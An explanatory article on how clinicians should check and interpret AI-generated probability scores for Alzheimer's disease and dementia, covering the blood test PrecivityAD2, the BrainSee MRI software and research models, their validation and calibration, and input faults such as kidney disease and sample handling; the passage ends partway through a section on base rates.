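# Checking and overseeing AI probability scores in neurological diagnosis

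## What the scores are and how they are produced

In neurology, a probability score is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100, that a software tool reports as the likelihood of a disease, of the brain changes typical of a disease, or of future decline. The tool calculates it from data such as blood measurements, brain scans, genetic findings and memory test scores. A tool that combines several kinds of data is called a multimodal model. Most scores concern Alzheimer's disease and other causes of dementia, a loss of mental ability severe enough to interfere with daily life. Clinicians receive the score alongside the ordinary results and must decide how much weight to give it.

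Suppose a 72-year-old woman tells her neurologist that she has begun to miss appointments and repeat questions. She has a blood test, an MRI scan and memory tests, and her report gives a score of 0.80. Depending on the tool, the score may refer to whether she has protein deposits in her brain now, what is causing her forgetfulness, or whether she will develop dementia within five years. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, so 0.80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that she has Alzheimer's disease.

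### What a score of 0.80 can refer to

Alzheimer's disease involves two abnormal protein deposits in the brain, plaques of amyloid-beta and tangles of tau, and traces of both proteins reach the blood. PrecivityAD2, a blood test from C2N Diagnostics, measures two forms of amyloid-beta (Aβ42 and Aβ40) and two forms of tau, one with a phosphate group at position 217 (p-tau217) and one without. An algorithm turns the four measurements into the Amyloid Probability Score 2 (APS2), which runs from 0 to 100. According to the clearance summary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), C2N trained the algorithm on 583 people with cognitive impairment. The reference standard, the test whose result is treated as the truth, was amyloid PET, a scan in which a radioactive tracer makes plaques visible. An APS2 of 80 is therefore an estimate of what such a scan would show now.

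A person can have amyloid in the brain without it causing their symptoms. C2N later tested the score in 1,142 people whose amyloid status was known from PET or spinal fluid. Amyloid was present in 24% of those with subjective cognitive decline, who report problems but perform normally on tests. It was present in 54% of those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent daily life, and in 70% of those with dementia. The other 30% of people with dementia had no detectable amyloid, so something other than Alzheimer's disease presumably explained their condition. Amyloid without symptoms is also common, because plaques begin to form 15 to 20 years before symptoms, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Clears PrecivityAD2 Alzheimer Blood Test for Symptomatic Patients 40 and Older* (2026). A 72-year-old may well have plaques but be forgetful for another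 reason.

*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a Boston University model that estimates the likelihood of different causes of dementia. The model was built from the records of 51,269 people in nine research cohorts. It returns thirteen probabilities, one each for normal cognition, MCI and dementia, and one for each of ten causes. The causes include Alzheimer's disease, vascular, Lewy body and frontotemporal dementia, and treatable conditions such as normal pressure hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) and depression. A panel of neurologists grouped the causes according to which specialists would treat the patient, so depression and schizophrenia share a category. The ten probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because a patient can have more than one cause. Our patient could score 0.80 for Alzheimer's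 disease and 0.55 for vascular dementia, and many older people have both.

The reference standard was the diagnosis recorded in each cohort. A score of 0.80 for Alzheimer's disease therefore estimates how likely it is that specialists at a research centre would have named it as a main or contributing cause, and any mistakes they made carry over into the score. Xue and colleagues later checked the scores against firmer evidence. On average, people with positive amyloid or tau scans had higher Alzheimer's scores than people with negative ones, and among those who had died and been autopsied, scores rose with the severity of the disease in the brain. These averages support the model as a whole but do not show how often it is right about an individual.

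BrainSee, software from the company Darmiyan, is used to assess whether people with amnestic MCI, the form in which memory is the main difficulty, will progress to Alzheimer's dementia within five years. Its inputs are age, sex, brain tissue volumes from an ordinary MRI scan, and two clinical scores. These are the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of orientation and memory, and the Clinical Dementia Rating, which grades how much a person's problems affect daily life. The output is a number from 0 to 100 that looks like a percentage but is a "similarity score", according to the FDA's decision summary, copied on Innolitics' *BrainSee* page. A score above 50 means the patient's data look more like those of past patients who progressed, and a score below 50 means they look more like those of patients who did not. Near 50, the data resemble both groups.

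Even informed readers misinterpret this score. Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*, a report on a specialist news site for Alzheimer's research, says that a score of 70 indicates a 70% chance of dementia within five years. The FDA's wording does not support that reading, and it should take precedence because it defines what the agency authorised. When Darmiyan had 15 physicians try the software in a simulated clinic, users misunderstood the output or the purpose of the device three times. If the 0.80 on our patient's report came from a similarity score of 80, we can conclude only that she is closer to the people who progressed.

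*The Role of Clinical, Plasma, and Imaging Biomarkers in Assessing Future Dementia* (Rivera Sánchez, Mastenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth model, which predicts dementia from memory and attention tests, blood p-tau217 and *APOE4*, the best-established genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The study followed 469 people with subjective cognitive decline at memory clinics in southern Sweden, in two cohorts known as BioFINDER. Over about four years, 84 people developed dementia, 56 of them Alzheimer's dementia. Spinal fluid had shown abnormal amyloid at the start in 79% of the people who developed dementia, but also in 37% of those who had not developed it after an average of four to five years. Some of the latter will decline later, but within a period that matters to a patient making plans, a positive amyloid result does not give the same information as a forecast of dementia.

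### From test results to a number between 0 and 1

Every tool starts by turning its inputs into numbers. For its blood test, C2N's laboratory divides the concentration of Aβ42 by that of Aβ40 and expresses p-tau217 as a percentage of its unphosphorylated form. BrainSee reduces an MRI scan to a set of tissue volumes. The conversion is harder for the Boston model, which accepts up to 391 items of non-imaging information as well as several types of MRI scan. It converts each item into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. It uses multiplication for a quantity such as age and looks up a stored list for a category such as sex. A separate neural network condenses the millions of three-dimensional picture points in a scan into 256 numbers.

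The tool then combines these numbers. In the simplest case it multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. C2N keeps its algorithm secret, so the weights that follow are invented. Suppose our patient's p-tau217 percentage lies 1.2 standard deviations above the average and her Aβ42/40 ratio 0.45 below it (a low ratio points towards plaques). With a weight of 1.1 for tau, −0.6 for amyloid and a starting value of −0.2, the sum is

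z = −0.2 + (1.1 × 1.2) + (−0.6 × −0.45) = 1.39.

A sum like this can take any value, positive or negative. The last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, usually with the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.39)) ≈ 0.80.

A sum of zero would give 0.50, and a large negative sum would give a value close to 0. The Boston model ends with the same kind of function, applied once for each of its thirteen outputs. Before that step, it uses a transformer, a type of neural network in which the effect of one input can depend on all the others. A poor memory score may therefore count differently in a patient with a history of stroke.

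Forecasts over time often use a different method. Rivera Sánchez and colleagues used Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate at which people develop dementia. In their fullest model, which added MRI measures, carrying *APOE4* multiplied the rate of Alzheimer's dementia by 5.6, and each standard deviation increase in p-tau217 multiplied it by 2.4. A carrier would therefore have about 13 times the rate of an otherwise identical non-carrier whose p-tau217 is one standard deviation lower. The *APOE4* estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 11.8, because there were only 56 cases. Turning these multipliers into a probability such as "0.80 within five years" also requires the underlying rate in people without these risk factors. The researchers did not calculate such probabilities and left prediction for individual patients to future research.

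The weights come from training. A computer runs the formula on past patients whose diagnosis is known, measures how far its outputs miss, and adjusts the weights to shrink the misses. The choice of how to measure a miss affects what the final score means. Xue and colleagues used focal loss, which reduces the penalty for cases the model already handles well. An affected patient scored at 0.9 contributes 1% of the ordinary penalty, and one scored at 0.5 contributes 25%. They also made affected patients count more where a cause was rare, as with prion disease, which only 114 of the 51,269 participants had. Without such a correction, a model can do well in training by ignoring rare diseases. But the correction tends to push scores for those diseases above their actual frequency, so a reader who treats the score as a plain percentage will overestimate the risk.

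### Measuring how good a score is

The most common measures first convert the score into a yes or no. Darmiyan tested BrainSee on the records of 198 people with amnestic MCI, counting a score above 50 as a prediction of dementia. The software identified 86 of the 118 people who progressed to Alzheimer's dementia within five years, a sensitivity of 73%, and correctly cleared 77 of the 80 who did not, a specificity of 96%. A lower cut-off would catch more of the people who progressed but wrongly alarm more of the others. Darmiyan had tuned the software to avoid false alarms, and the FDA accepted the missed cases on the grounds that people with MCI are likely to stay under observation anyway. The analysis left out another 209 eligible patients, more than it included, because their outcome was unclear. Most of them had not completed five years of follow-up. If frail patients were more likely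 to be left out, the published figures may not hold for them.

Discrimination describes how well a score ranks patients, whatever the cut-off. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen affected person has a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected person. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For forecasts over time, the corresponding measure is the C-index, the chance that of two people, the one who develops dementia sooner had the higher predicted risk. The Swedish model of cognitive tests, p-tau217 and *APOE4* reached 0.91 for Alzheimer's dementia. With p-tau217 as the only marker, alongside age, sex and education, it reached 0.86. Adding MRI measures to the combined model raised the result only to 0.92.

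A single AUROC can give an incomplete picture of a model's performance. For the ten causes of dementia, Xue and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 when they pool all the diagnoses and 0.91 when each cause counts equally. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many of the people a model flags for a disease do not have it. That figure is 0.70 pooled and only 0.36 when each cause counts equally, so the model is evidently much better at the common causes than at the rare ones. When two causes were present at once, the mean AUROC was 0.78. The AUROC for telling normal cognition, MCI and dementia apart was 0.94 in all the test data together, but 0.68 in the Framingham Heart Study, a community cohort that lacked 94% of the inputs available in the main dataset. The model learned to cope with missing inputs because its developers hid random ones during training,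 so it returns a probability to the same number of decimal places whether a patient has a handful of results or hundreds.

None of this establishes that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of having the condition. If a tool is calibrated, about 80 in 100 patients who score 0.80 will turn out to have the condition. Calibration and discrimination are independent of each other. Halving every score would turn our patient's 0.80 into 0.40 but leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The performance measures that Xue and colleagues list in their methods cover ranking and correct classification but not calibration. The APS2 scale does not appear to be a plain percentage. According to the FDA summary, 77% of the people who scored between 27.5 and 66.5 had amyloid, which is more than even the highest score in that band would suggest.

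### Explaining a score and validating it

Many tools give an explanation with the score, such as a list of the test results that raised or lowered it, or a coloured map laid over the scan. The explanation describes which inputs affected the score. Validation is a separate check of whether the scores agree with the reference standard in patients whose data were not used to develop the model, and a tool can have either without the other.

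BrainSee has been validated to some extent, but outsiders have little explanation of how it produces its scores. Nick Fox of University College London suggested to Alzforum that much of its predictive power might come from shrinkage of the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory that radiologists have measured for decades. Darmiyan replied with a comparison in 409 patients in which hippocampal volume alone had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 78%, against 84% and 82% for BrainSee. The comparison shows that the software adds something to hippocampal volume, but not what it adds. Part of the gain may come from the two clinical scores, as a commenter from Stanford University suspected. A clinician could still rely on such a tool if it had proved accurate in enough patients like hers. An accurate explanation, however, is not enough to make a score reliable. Suppose the report on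 our patient correctly attributes most of her 0.80 to a poor result on a word-list test, but she had left her hearing aids at home that day. The score would be misleading even though the explanation described the calculation accurately.

Some forms of validation are stricter than others. Rivera Sánchez and colleagues tested their model by cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back a fifth of the participants, fit the model to the rest and test it on those held back. The C-index fell from 0.91 to 0.89, which suggests that the model had not merely memorised its data. But all the participants came from the same Swedish clinics, and the researchers name the lack of an external cohort as the study's main limitation. The Boston model has undergone a stricter test on two cohorts not used in its training, with the mixed results already described.

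### Which tools are in clinical use

PrecivityAD2 and BrainSee have the FDA's permission for clinical use in the United States, while the Boston and BioFINDER models are still used only for research. C2N obtained clearance for PrecivityAD2 on 19 August 2026 by showing that it was substantially equivalent to a test already on the market, Fujirebio's spinal-fluid test for amyloid. BrainSee had no such predecessor, so in January 2024 the FDA created a new device category for it, prognostic software for MCI. The FDA's product database lists Darmiyan as the only manufacturer in that category. The agency required a further study of BrainSee after launch, partly because 90% of the patients in the validation study were white.

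C2N had been selling PrecivityAD2 since 2023 as a laboratory-developed test, which does not require clearance. Patient Care's *FDA Clears First-of-Its-Kind Alzheimer Blood Test for Adults With Cognitive Symptoms* (2026) expected the cleared version to become available later in 2026. It was the third blood test for Alzheimer's disease to gain clearance, and the fourth, Roche's Elecsys pTau217, followed within days (Alzheimer's Association, 2026). According to the charity BrightFocus, Elecsys compares the level of one protein with a benchmark, while PrecivityAD2 calculates a probability score from several. Both test for current amyloid. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that nobody has established the safety and effectiveness of Elecsys for predicting dementia.

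The FDA describes both PrecivityAD2 and BrainSee as aids to clinical assessment and rules out their use as stand-alone tests. PrecivityAD2 is for adults aged 40 and over with signs or symptoms of cognitive impairment, which includes our patient from her first visit. The FDA order for BrainSee specifies people aged 55 to 95 who have been diagnosed with amnestic MCI. Our patient is the right age, but her memory complaints don't amount to that diagnosis, and BrainSee may not be used to make it. Her neurologist would have to establish amnestic MCI by other means before a BrainSee score could apply to her.

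## Checking that the score fits the patient and that its inputs are sound

A score can be unreliable before anyone interprets it, either because the developers built the tool for a different kind of patient or because there was a problem with the tests used to calculate the score. The tool's label, the laboratory report and the patient's medical record are usually enough to check for both problems.

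### Whether the tool is for this patient

Suppose further testing shows that our 72-year-old has amnestic MCI after all. She now meets BrainSee's indication, the official statement of whom it is for, but Darmiyan may not have tested the software on people like her. According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, participants in the validation study needed a memory complaint, an abnormal memory result recorded by a clinician, impairment in at least two areas of cognition, and no significant difficulty with complex daily activities. Many clinicians also diagnose amnestic MCI when only memory is impaired. Patients with that diagnosis fit the indication, but none were among the 198 people whose results were used to calculate the software's accuracy.

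The study also excluded people with stroke, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy, multiple sclerosis, normal pressure hydrocephalus or lasting damage from a head injury. Several of these conditions can themselves impair memory, and they are common in memory clinics. Darmiyan warns on the label against using the software in patients with certain coexisting conditions. If our patient's MRI showed an old stroke, her neurologist should disregard the score, even if it looked plausible.

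News reports are no substitute for the label. Shapiro's *BrainSee test is now FDA-approved to predict Alzheimer’s dementia* doesn't mention the age range or the exclusions, and it cites an accuracy of 91% in a study of 107 people. In the study the FDA describes, BrainSee classified 163 of 198 people (82%) correctly.

The label also restricts who may order a test and who may be tested. BrainSee is available only on prescription. PrecivityAD2 is for health professionals experienced in evaluating cognitive impairment, according to Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears PrecivityAD2 Blood Test to Aid Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (2026). The FDA has not cleared it for screening. Our patient's 45-year-old daughter is old enough for the test and may be worried about her own risk, but without symptoms she falls outside its intended use.

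Accuracy can also depend on where patients seek help. Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, tested an automated p-tau217 assay, Lumipulse, in 1,767 people with cognitive symptoms. A cut-off set at a memory clinic in Malmö and applied unchanged elsewhere correctly classified 89 to 91% of patients at specialist clinics in Gothenburg, Barcelona and Brescia, but 85% in Swedish primary care, where patients were older. Accuracy varied little with the stage of impairment, staying between 86 and 89% in subjective decline, MCI and dementia. *Performance of a fully automated plasma tau phosphorylated at threonine 217 immunoassay* reports a similar result in an unselected group of patients, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.92 in subjective decline, MCI and mild dementia. Clinicians can therefore use a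 blood test for amyloid even when they are somewhat uncertain about the patient's stage. They cannot do the same with BrainSee, because it compares every patient with people who had amnestic MCI, and its similarity score has no meaning for someone who already has dementia.

### What counted as the right answer

The next thing to look up is the reference standard. For BrainSee, panels of clinicians decided at each visit whether a participant had amnestic MCI or probable Alzheimer's disease, and three physicians then confirmed whether the person had progressed. These clinical diagnoses do not require proof of amyloid, and they are often wrong about the underlying disease. Palmqvist and colleagues cite estimates that doctors working without biomarkers misclassify up to 35% of patients in specialist clinics and 39% in primary care.

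Testing a model against more clinicians' diagnoses will not reveal the errors it learned from such diagnoses in training. If clinicians regularly mistake Lewy body dementia for Alzheimer's disease, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. Xue and colleagues also compared the Boston model's scores with PET scans and autopsies, which can reveal such errors.

Developers can avoid the problem by training models to predict scan results instead. *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease* describes a 2025 model that uses MRI, genetics, cognitive tests and medical history from 12,185 people to estimate whether PET would show amyloid or tau. Its AUROC was 0.79 for amyloid and 0.84 for tau. The Boston model's higher figures do not show that it is better, because the two models predict different things. A clinician considering a drug that removes amyloid needs to know whether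 amyloid is present, and a PET-trained score estimates that directly. To judge whether amyloid is causing the symptoms, her neurologist still has to consider how they began and whether another disease explains them better.

Even "amyloid-positive" has more than one definition. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 Cutoffs for Amyloid Pathology and Kidney Function*, set the threshold at 25.5 on the Centiloid scale, which measures amyloid on a PET scan. The study of unselected patients used 30, and Palmqvist and colleagues relied mainly on a ratio of proteins in spinal fluid. A person who scored 27 would be positive under the first threshold and negative under the second. The difference matters little for patients with heavy deposits, but it can change the result for someone near the threshold.

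### Faults in the blood result

Kidney disease can produce a high p-tau217 in someone without amyloid. This is probably because failing kidneys clear less of the protein from the blood, according to the review *Cutting through the noise*. Yun and colleagues tested this effect in 2,571 Korean participants who had a blood test and a PET scan, on average four days apart. With an ALZpath assay and a single cut-off, specificity was 87% in the whole group but 49% in people with chronic kidney disease, defined as an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a standard measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) below 60. Of the 82 people with kidney disease but no amyloid, 42 tested positive. Among those with an eGFR below 45, 15 of the 18 without amyloid tested positive. A Roche assay performed similarly, with a specificity of 56% in people with an eGFR below 60 and 18% in those below 45.

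Almost all of these errors are false positives. With the ALZpath assay, 95% of people with kidney disease who tested negative lacked amyloid. If our patient's eGFR were 40, her neurologist could conclude very little from a positive p-tau217, but a negative one would still be useful. Yun and colleagues suggest a higher cut-off for such patients, which raised accuracy from 65% to 83%. But they chose and tested it on the same people, so it will probably be less accurate in other patients.

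Other studies found a milder effect. Palmqvist and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy in patients with kidney disease. When they used two cut-offs, about a fifth of these patients fell in the intermediate zone between them. In *Prospective evaluation of plasma pTau217 stability for the detection of Alzheimer’s disease*, five of the seven patients with kidney disease but no amyloid fell in a wide intermediate zone, and none tested positive. Differences in cut-offs and in the severity of kidney disease may explain much of the disagreement. Until that is settled, it is sensible to follow *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis*, a position paper from two Italian professional societies, which advises confirming the result with spinal fluid or PET if the patient has kidney disease. The paper also lists amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and prion disease as conditions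 that can raise p-tau in the blood.

Anaemia has a smaller effect in the same direction. Specificity with the ALZpath assay fell to 66% in anaemic participants, and kidney disease accounted for only part of the fall. The evidence on body weight is less clear. *Anemia, iron deficiency, and blood biomarkers for Alzheimer disease* explains that heavier people have a larger blood volume, which dilutes p-tau217 and could hide amyloid. Yun and colleagues found that overall accuracy hardly changed with weight. But the Roche assay detected amyloid in 84% of the obese people who had it, compared with 93% in the whole group. Only 49 obese people had amyloid, so the true difference could be larger or negligible.

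PrecivityAD2 may avoid many of these problems because it uses a ratio. If poor filtration raises both phosphorylated and unphosphorylated tau by 40%, the ratio does not change:

(1.4 × p-tau217) / (1.4 × unphosphorylated tau217) = p-tau217 / unphosphorylated tau217.

Yun and colleagues found no link between this ratio and kidney function, anaemia or weight in 304 people, but only nine of them had kidney disease, and some of the researchers were C2N employees. Practical Neurology reports that C2N also claims stable performance across twelve groups of chronic disease. The argument for the ratio is good, but the evidence in severe kidney disease is still limited.

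Interpreting a value requires knowing which assay produced it, because cut-offs differ. In the same Korean registry, the best single cut-off was 0.44 picograms per millilitre on the ALZpath assay and 0.316 on Roche's. Palmqvist and colleagues used 0.27 on Lumipulse. A result of 0.35 would be negative on ALZpath but positive on the other two. If a hospital changes supplier, a multimodal model trained on the old assay will process the new results as if they came from the old one unless someone converts them.

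Faults in handling the sample are harder to spot because the report looks normal. *Differences in Alzheimer's disease blood biomarker stability* (Figdore, Schuder and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to plasma samples from ten patients left at room temperature. After six hours, Aβ42 concentration had fallen by more than 15%, while p-tau217 stayed stable. Some tests divide p-tau217 by Aβ42, and a 15% fall in the denominator raises that ratio by 18% (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18). A true ratio of 0.0066 would become 0.0078 and cross the study's cut-off of 0.0075. In the study, one of the two initially negative samples turned positive after prolonged storage. The ratio of Aβ42 to Aβ40, which PrecivityAD2 uses, barely changed because both proteins declined together.

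The collection tube can have an even larger effect. *Evidence‐based standardized sample handling protocol for accurate blood‐based Alzheimer's disease biomarker measurement* (Verberk, Gouda and colleagues, 2025) compared blood samples from the same people in different tubes against the standard tube, which contains the anticoagulant EDTA. Serum p-tau217 was 30% lower on one platform, 39% higher on another and unchanged on a third. Lithium heparin tubes lowered C2N's tau ratio by 39%, enough to conceal disease in some patients.

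Findings conflict on whether freezing, the usual way to preserve a sample, affects p-tau217 readings. Figdore and colleagues found p-tau217 stable for 30 days in the freezer. In *Storage-dependent variability in Alzheimer disease-related plasma biomarker results*, a pilot study on the same Lumipulse platform, samples from twelve people gave lower p-tau217 readings after four weeks at −80 °C than when fresh. Both studies are small. If a result does not fit the patient, it is worth asking the laboratory which tube it received and how long the sample was kept before testing, and repeating the test if nobody knows.

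### Faults in the scan

BrainSee needs a three-dimensional T1-weighted MRI, a common scan that shows the brain's anatomy in detail. Experts inspected every scan in the validation study and accepted only those with a clear boundary between grey and white matter and no major distortion or blurring from movement. The published accuracy therefore applies to good scans, and the FDA summary gives no figure for poor ones. If a patient moves in the scanner, the boundary that software uses to measure tissue blurs. The software may then underestimate the amount of tissue, which looks like shrinkage. The neurologist can often see the blurring by opening the images, and Darmiyan advises on the label against using BrainSee when the inputs seem unreliable.

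Leaving out one of the MRI types that the Boston model uses degrades some of its outputs more than others. Xue and colleagues defined vascular dementia partly by extensive white matter damage, which shows best on a FLAIR scan. Without that scan, the model has less relevant information for its vascular score than for its Alzheimer's score. The researchers also discarded two-dimensional scans before training, so a clinic that takes only thick, separate slices lacks the kind of image the model learned from.

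Differences between scanners can also mislead a model. According to the review *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, MRI may carry information about age and the site where it was taken, and both can correlate with the diagnosis. If most patients in a training set came from one hospital and most healthy volunteers from another, a model could separate the groups by detecting differences between their scanners. It would fail at a third hospital, and nothing in the image would reveal why. Testing at many sites reduces this risk, and BrainSee's validation data came from 27 sites. A clinic can also compare scores before and after it replaces a scanner.

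### Faults in genetic and cognitive results

A genetic result does not change with age or illness, but a clerical error in it can badly distort the score. In the Swedish forecasting model, recording an *APOE4* carrier as a non-carrier would divide her estimated rate of Alzheimer's dementia by 5.6. Even when the genotype is correct, a multiplier estimated in southern Sweden may be too high for a patient with roots in Nigeria, because *APOE4* generally raises risk less in people of African descent than in people of European descent. By contrast, Palmqvist and colleagues found that *APOE* status did not affect how accurately the p-tau217 blood test detected disease.

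Memory tests also depend on hearing, sight, language and familiarity with being tested, and a problem with any of these lowers the result. Education is the easiest to quantify. In the main dataset of the Boston model, Xue and colleagues report an average of 15.8 years of education for people with normal cognition and 14.5 for those with Alzheimer's disease. The patients whom Palmqvist and colleagues studied in Barcelona had 8. A model that receives education as an input can learn to adjust for it, but mainly within the range in its training data. BrainSee does not take education into account, so a low Mini-Mental State result counts the same for a patient who left school at twelve as for a retired teacher. The FDA has asked Darmiyan to study people with less education after launch.

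Depression can slow thinking and weaken concentration, and BrainSee has no input for it either. The Boston model includes a depression questionnaire, but that helps only if the patient has completed it. Faults in cognitive tests rarely show in the total score, but the examiner may have noted, for instance, that the patient asked for every instruction twice or took the test in her second language. If the examiner recorded nothing, the clinician can ask the patient or her family how the test went.

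### Old results and missing results

Researchers usually test models on patients whose results were all collected at about the same time. For most of the Boston model's cohorts, Xue and colleagues required an MRI within six months of the diagnosis. In ordinary care, a score may combine this month's blood test with a scan from three years ago. Brain tissue shrinks as Alzheimer's disease advances, so an old scan tends to make the patient look healthier than she is. A memory test from a hospital stay makes her look more impaired than she is if an infection had confused her at the time. Clinicians can find both problems by checking the dates in her record, and the only real remedy is to repeat the scan or memory test.

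Other results will be missing altogether. A tool can require every input, as BrainSee does, or fill the gap with a typical value, which is called imputation. Imputation would treat our patient's unmeasured p-tau217 as average, which could be falsely reassuring. The Boston model uses masking, which blocks the vectors for missing results so that the network combines only the rest. Its developers hid inputs at random during training, but clinicians omit tests for reasons that can reveal something about the patient. For example, they may skip a long memory test because the patient is too impaired to finish it.

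Xue and colleagues removed groups of inputs from their main dataset and found that the scores remained reliable. They then tested the model on two outside cohorts. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study of research volunteers, lacked about 69% of the data in the main dataset, and the model separated normal cognition, MCI and dementia there with an AUROC of 0.91. In Framingham, where 94% of the inputs were missing, the AUROC was 0.68. These results suggest but do not establish that the model tolerates the loss of two thirds of its data and fails somewhere beyond that.

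The two cohorts differed in too many other ways to support that conclusion. Framingham recruited from the community, and a local panel assigned the diagnoses by its own rules. Its participants with Alzheimer's disease were on average 83 years old, compared with 75 in ADNI. They also had more advanced dementia, which should have made them easier to recognise. Missing data probably explain much of the drop, especially as the model could not reliably tell normal from mildly impaired people in Framingham, but how much is unknown. Deleting inputs from ADNI until it matched Framingham would measure the effect of missing data more directly. Both figures also concern the stage of impairment and do not show how well the model identifies the cause when data are missing. A clinician with only a few results should not assume that it can.

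### Age, sex and ethnicity

The blood test was less accurate in older people when it used a single cut-off. Palmqvist and colleagues classified 91% of people under 73 correctly, 87% of those between 73 and 80, and 83% of those aged 80 or over. The decline remained when they left out people with kidney disease. With two cut-offs the difference was no longer significant, but older patients were more likely to receive an intermediate result. C2N's tau ratio did not lose accuracy with age. Women with Alzheimer's pathology had higher p-tau217 than men, but this did not significantly change the test's accuracy for either sex.

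For the Boston model, Xue and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.88 in every subgroup by age, gender and race. This is encouraging, but the figure again refers to the stage of impairment. In the main dataset, 69 of the 2,898 people with frontotemporal dementia were Black, as were only five of those with prion disease. These numbers are too small to show whether the model recognises the rarer causes equally well in Black patients. All the Framingham participants were white.

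The evidence for BrainSee is even weaker. Its validation study included seven Black and seven Asian participants, and three in each group progressed to dementia. The Innolitics copy of the FDA summary lists these counts but not how many of the six the software identified, and a percentage based on three people would mean little. Our patient, at 72, is in the best-represented age group, since only 18 participants were 65 or younger and 16 were 85 or older. The Korean study can't show whether blood tests perform differently across ethnic groups, because it included no other ethnic group for comparison.

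### A checklist before using the score

Some failures make the score useless, and the clinician should then repeat the test or discard the score. After other failures, the score is still evidence but deserves less weight.

| What to check | The score is unusable if | The score is only weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | the patient's age, symptoms or diagnosis do not match the label, or she has an excluded condition | she matches the label but differs from the people in the validation study |
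| Reference standard | it does not address the clinician's question, for example an amyloid score used to establish the cause of symptoms | it consists of clinicians' diagnoses without biomarkers |
| Kidney function and anaemia | a positive score depends on plain p-tau217 and the eGFR is below 45 | the eGFR is between 45 and 60, or she is anaemic |
| Assay and blood sample | the laboratory used an assay or tube that the tool does not accept, or let a sample for a p-tau217/Aβ42 ratio stand for six hours or more | nobody can confirm how the laboratory stored the sample |
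| MRI | the required scan is missing or visibly blurred | an optional scan is missing, or the clinic has changed its scanner |
| *APOE* | the recorded genotype is wrong | her ancestry differs from that of the people used for training |
| Cognitive tests | she could not hear, see or understand the tasks | she is depressed or has had little schooling |
| Dates | she has had a stroke or another major change since one of the tests | the tests are more than about six months apart |
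| Missing results | a required input is missing, or the tool had almost nothing to work with | several optional inputs are missing |
| Age, sex and ethnicity | the label excludes her group | the validation study included few people like her |

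## Reading the probability: calibration, base rates and cut-offs

Suppose the tool suits our patient, the laboratory handled her blood properly and no important result is missing. Her neurologist can then ask how often patients with her score of 0.80 have the condition. The answer may be 98%, 80% or 50%, depending on the tool and the clinic.

### Testing calibration in a clinic

The most direct way to check calibration is to compare past scores with reference-standard results. A clinic takes consecutive patients who had both a score and, say, an amyloid PET scan, groups them by score and counts how many in each group had amyloid. Suppose 50 patients scored around 0.80 and PET showed amyloid in 28 of them. The observed rate is 28 / 50 = 56%, but if the tool were calibrated, it would be about 80%, or 40 patients.

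Chance could account for part of the gap. A common approximation for the 95% interval around an observed rate p in n patients is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50) ≈ 0.56 ± 0.14,

or about 42 to 70%. Since 80% lies well outside this range, the tool almost certainly overestimates the probability for such patients in this clinic. Six positive scans in ten patients would give a similar rate, but the interval would run from roughly 30 to 90% and settle nothing. A small clinic may need to combine several years of results or share data with others, and it should repeat the check from time to time because patients and assays change.

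The result also depends on who has a scan. If neurologists order PET mainly when they doubt a high score, the scanned patients will include too many of the tool's mistakes, and the observed rate will be too low. Scanning every patient over a fixed period, or a random sample of them, avoids this bias. Checking a five-year forecast requires five years of follow-up. An index that looks like a probability but isn't one, such as BrainSee's similarity score, has to be converted into a probability before it can be checked in this way.

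Even the reference standard is uncertain in some patients. In the clearance study for Elecsys pTau217, Roche had six trained readers judge each of 958 PET scans. The readers split three to three on 84 scans, according to the FDA summary. Roche broke these ties by discarding the vote of the reader who agreed least with spinal-fluid results. Most clinics have only one reader per scan, so a gap of a few percentage points between the score and the observed rate may reflect how that person reads scans.

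A high AUROC does not remove the need to check calibration, because halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking either. A tool that gives every patient the clinic's base rate, the share of its patients who have the condition, is calibrated on average but has an AUROC of only 0.5.

The Amyloid Probability Score 2 (APS2) shows how hard calibration can be to judge even when the ranking is excellent. In *Clinical validation of the PrecivityAD2 blood test*, Meyer, Kirmess and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 in the 583 people whose data they used to develop the score. It reached 0.95 in an independent group, according to the Global Neurology Academy. Scores between 27.5 and 66.5 looked too low because 77% of people in that band had amyloid, but this figure combines two reference standards. The FDA summary for PrecivityAD2 also gives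 separate rates of 57.5% when PET was the standard and 82% when it was spinal fluid.

The PET figure lies within the range of the scores. APS2 may therefore be reasonably well calibrated against PET, on which C2N trained it, but underestimate what spinal fluid tests would show. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two standards were used on different people and only 40 of those with PET had a score in this range. Even so, a percentage given with an APS2 result is incomplete without the name of the reference standard.

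### How the base rate changes the meaning of a result

A test with the same error rates in two clinics can give positive results that deserve very different degrees of trust. In a memory clinic where 600 of 1,000 patients have amyloid, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly identifies 540 of those 600 and wrongly flags 40 of the 400 without it. Of the 580 positive results, 540 (93%) are correct.

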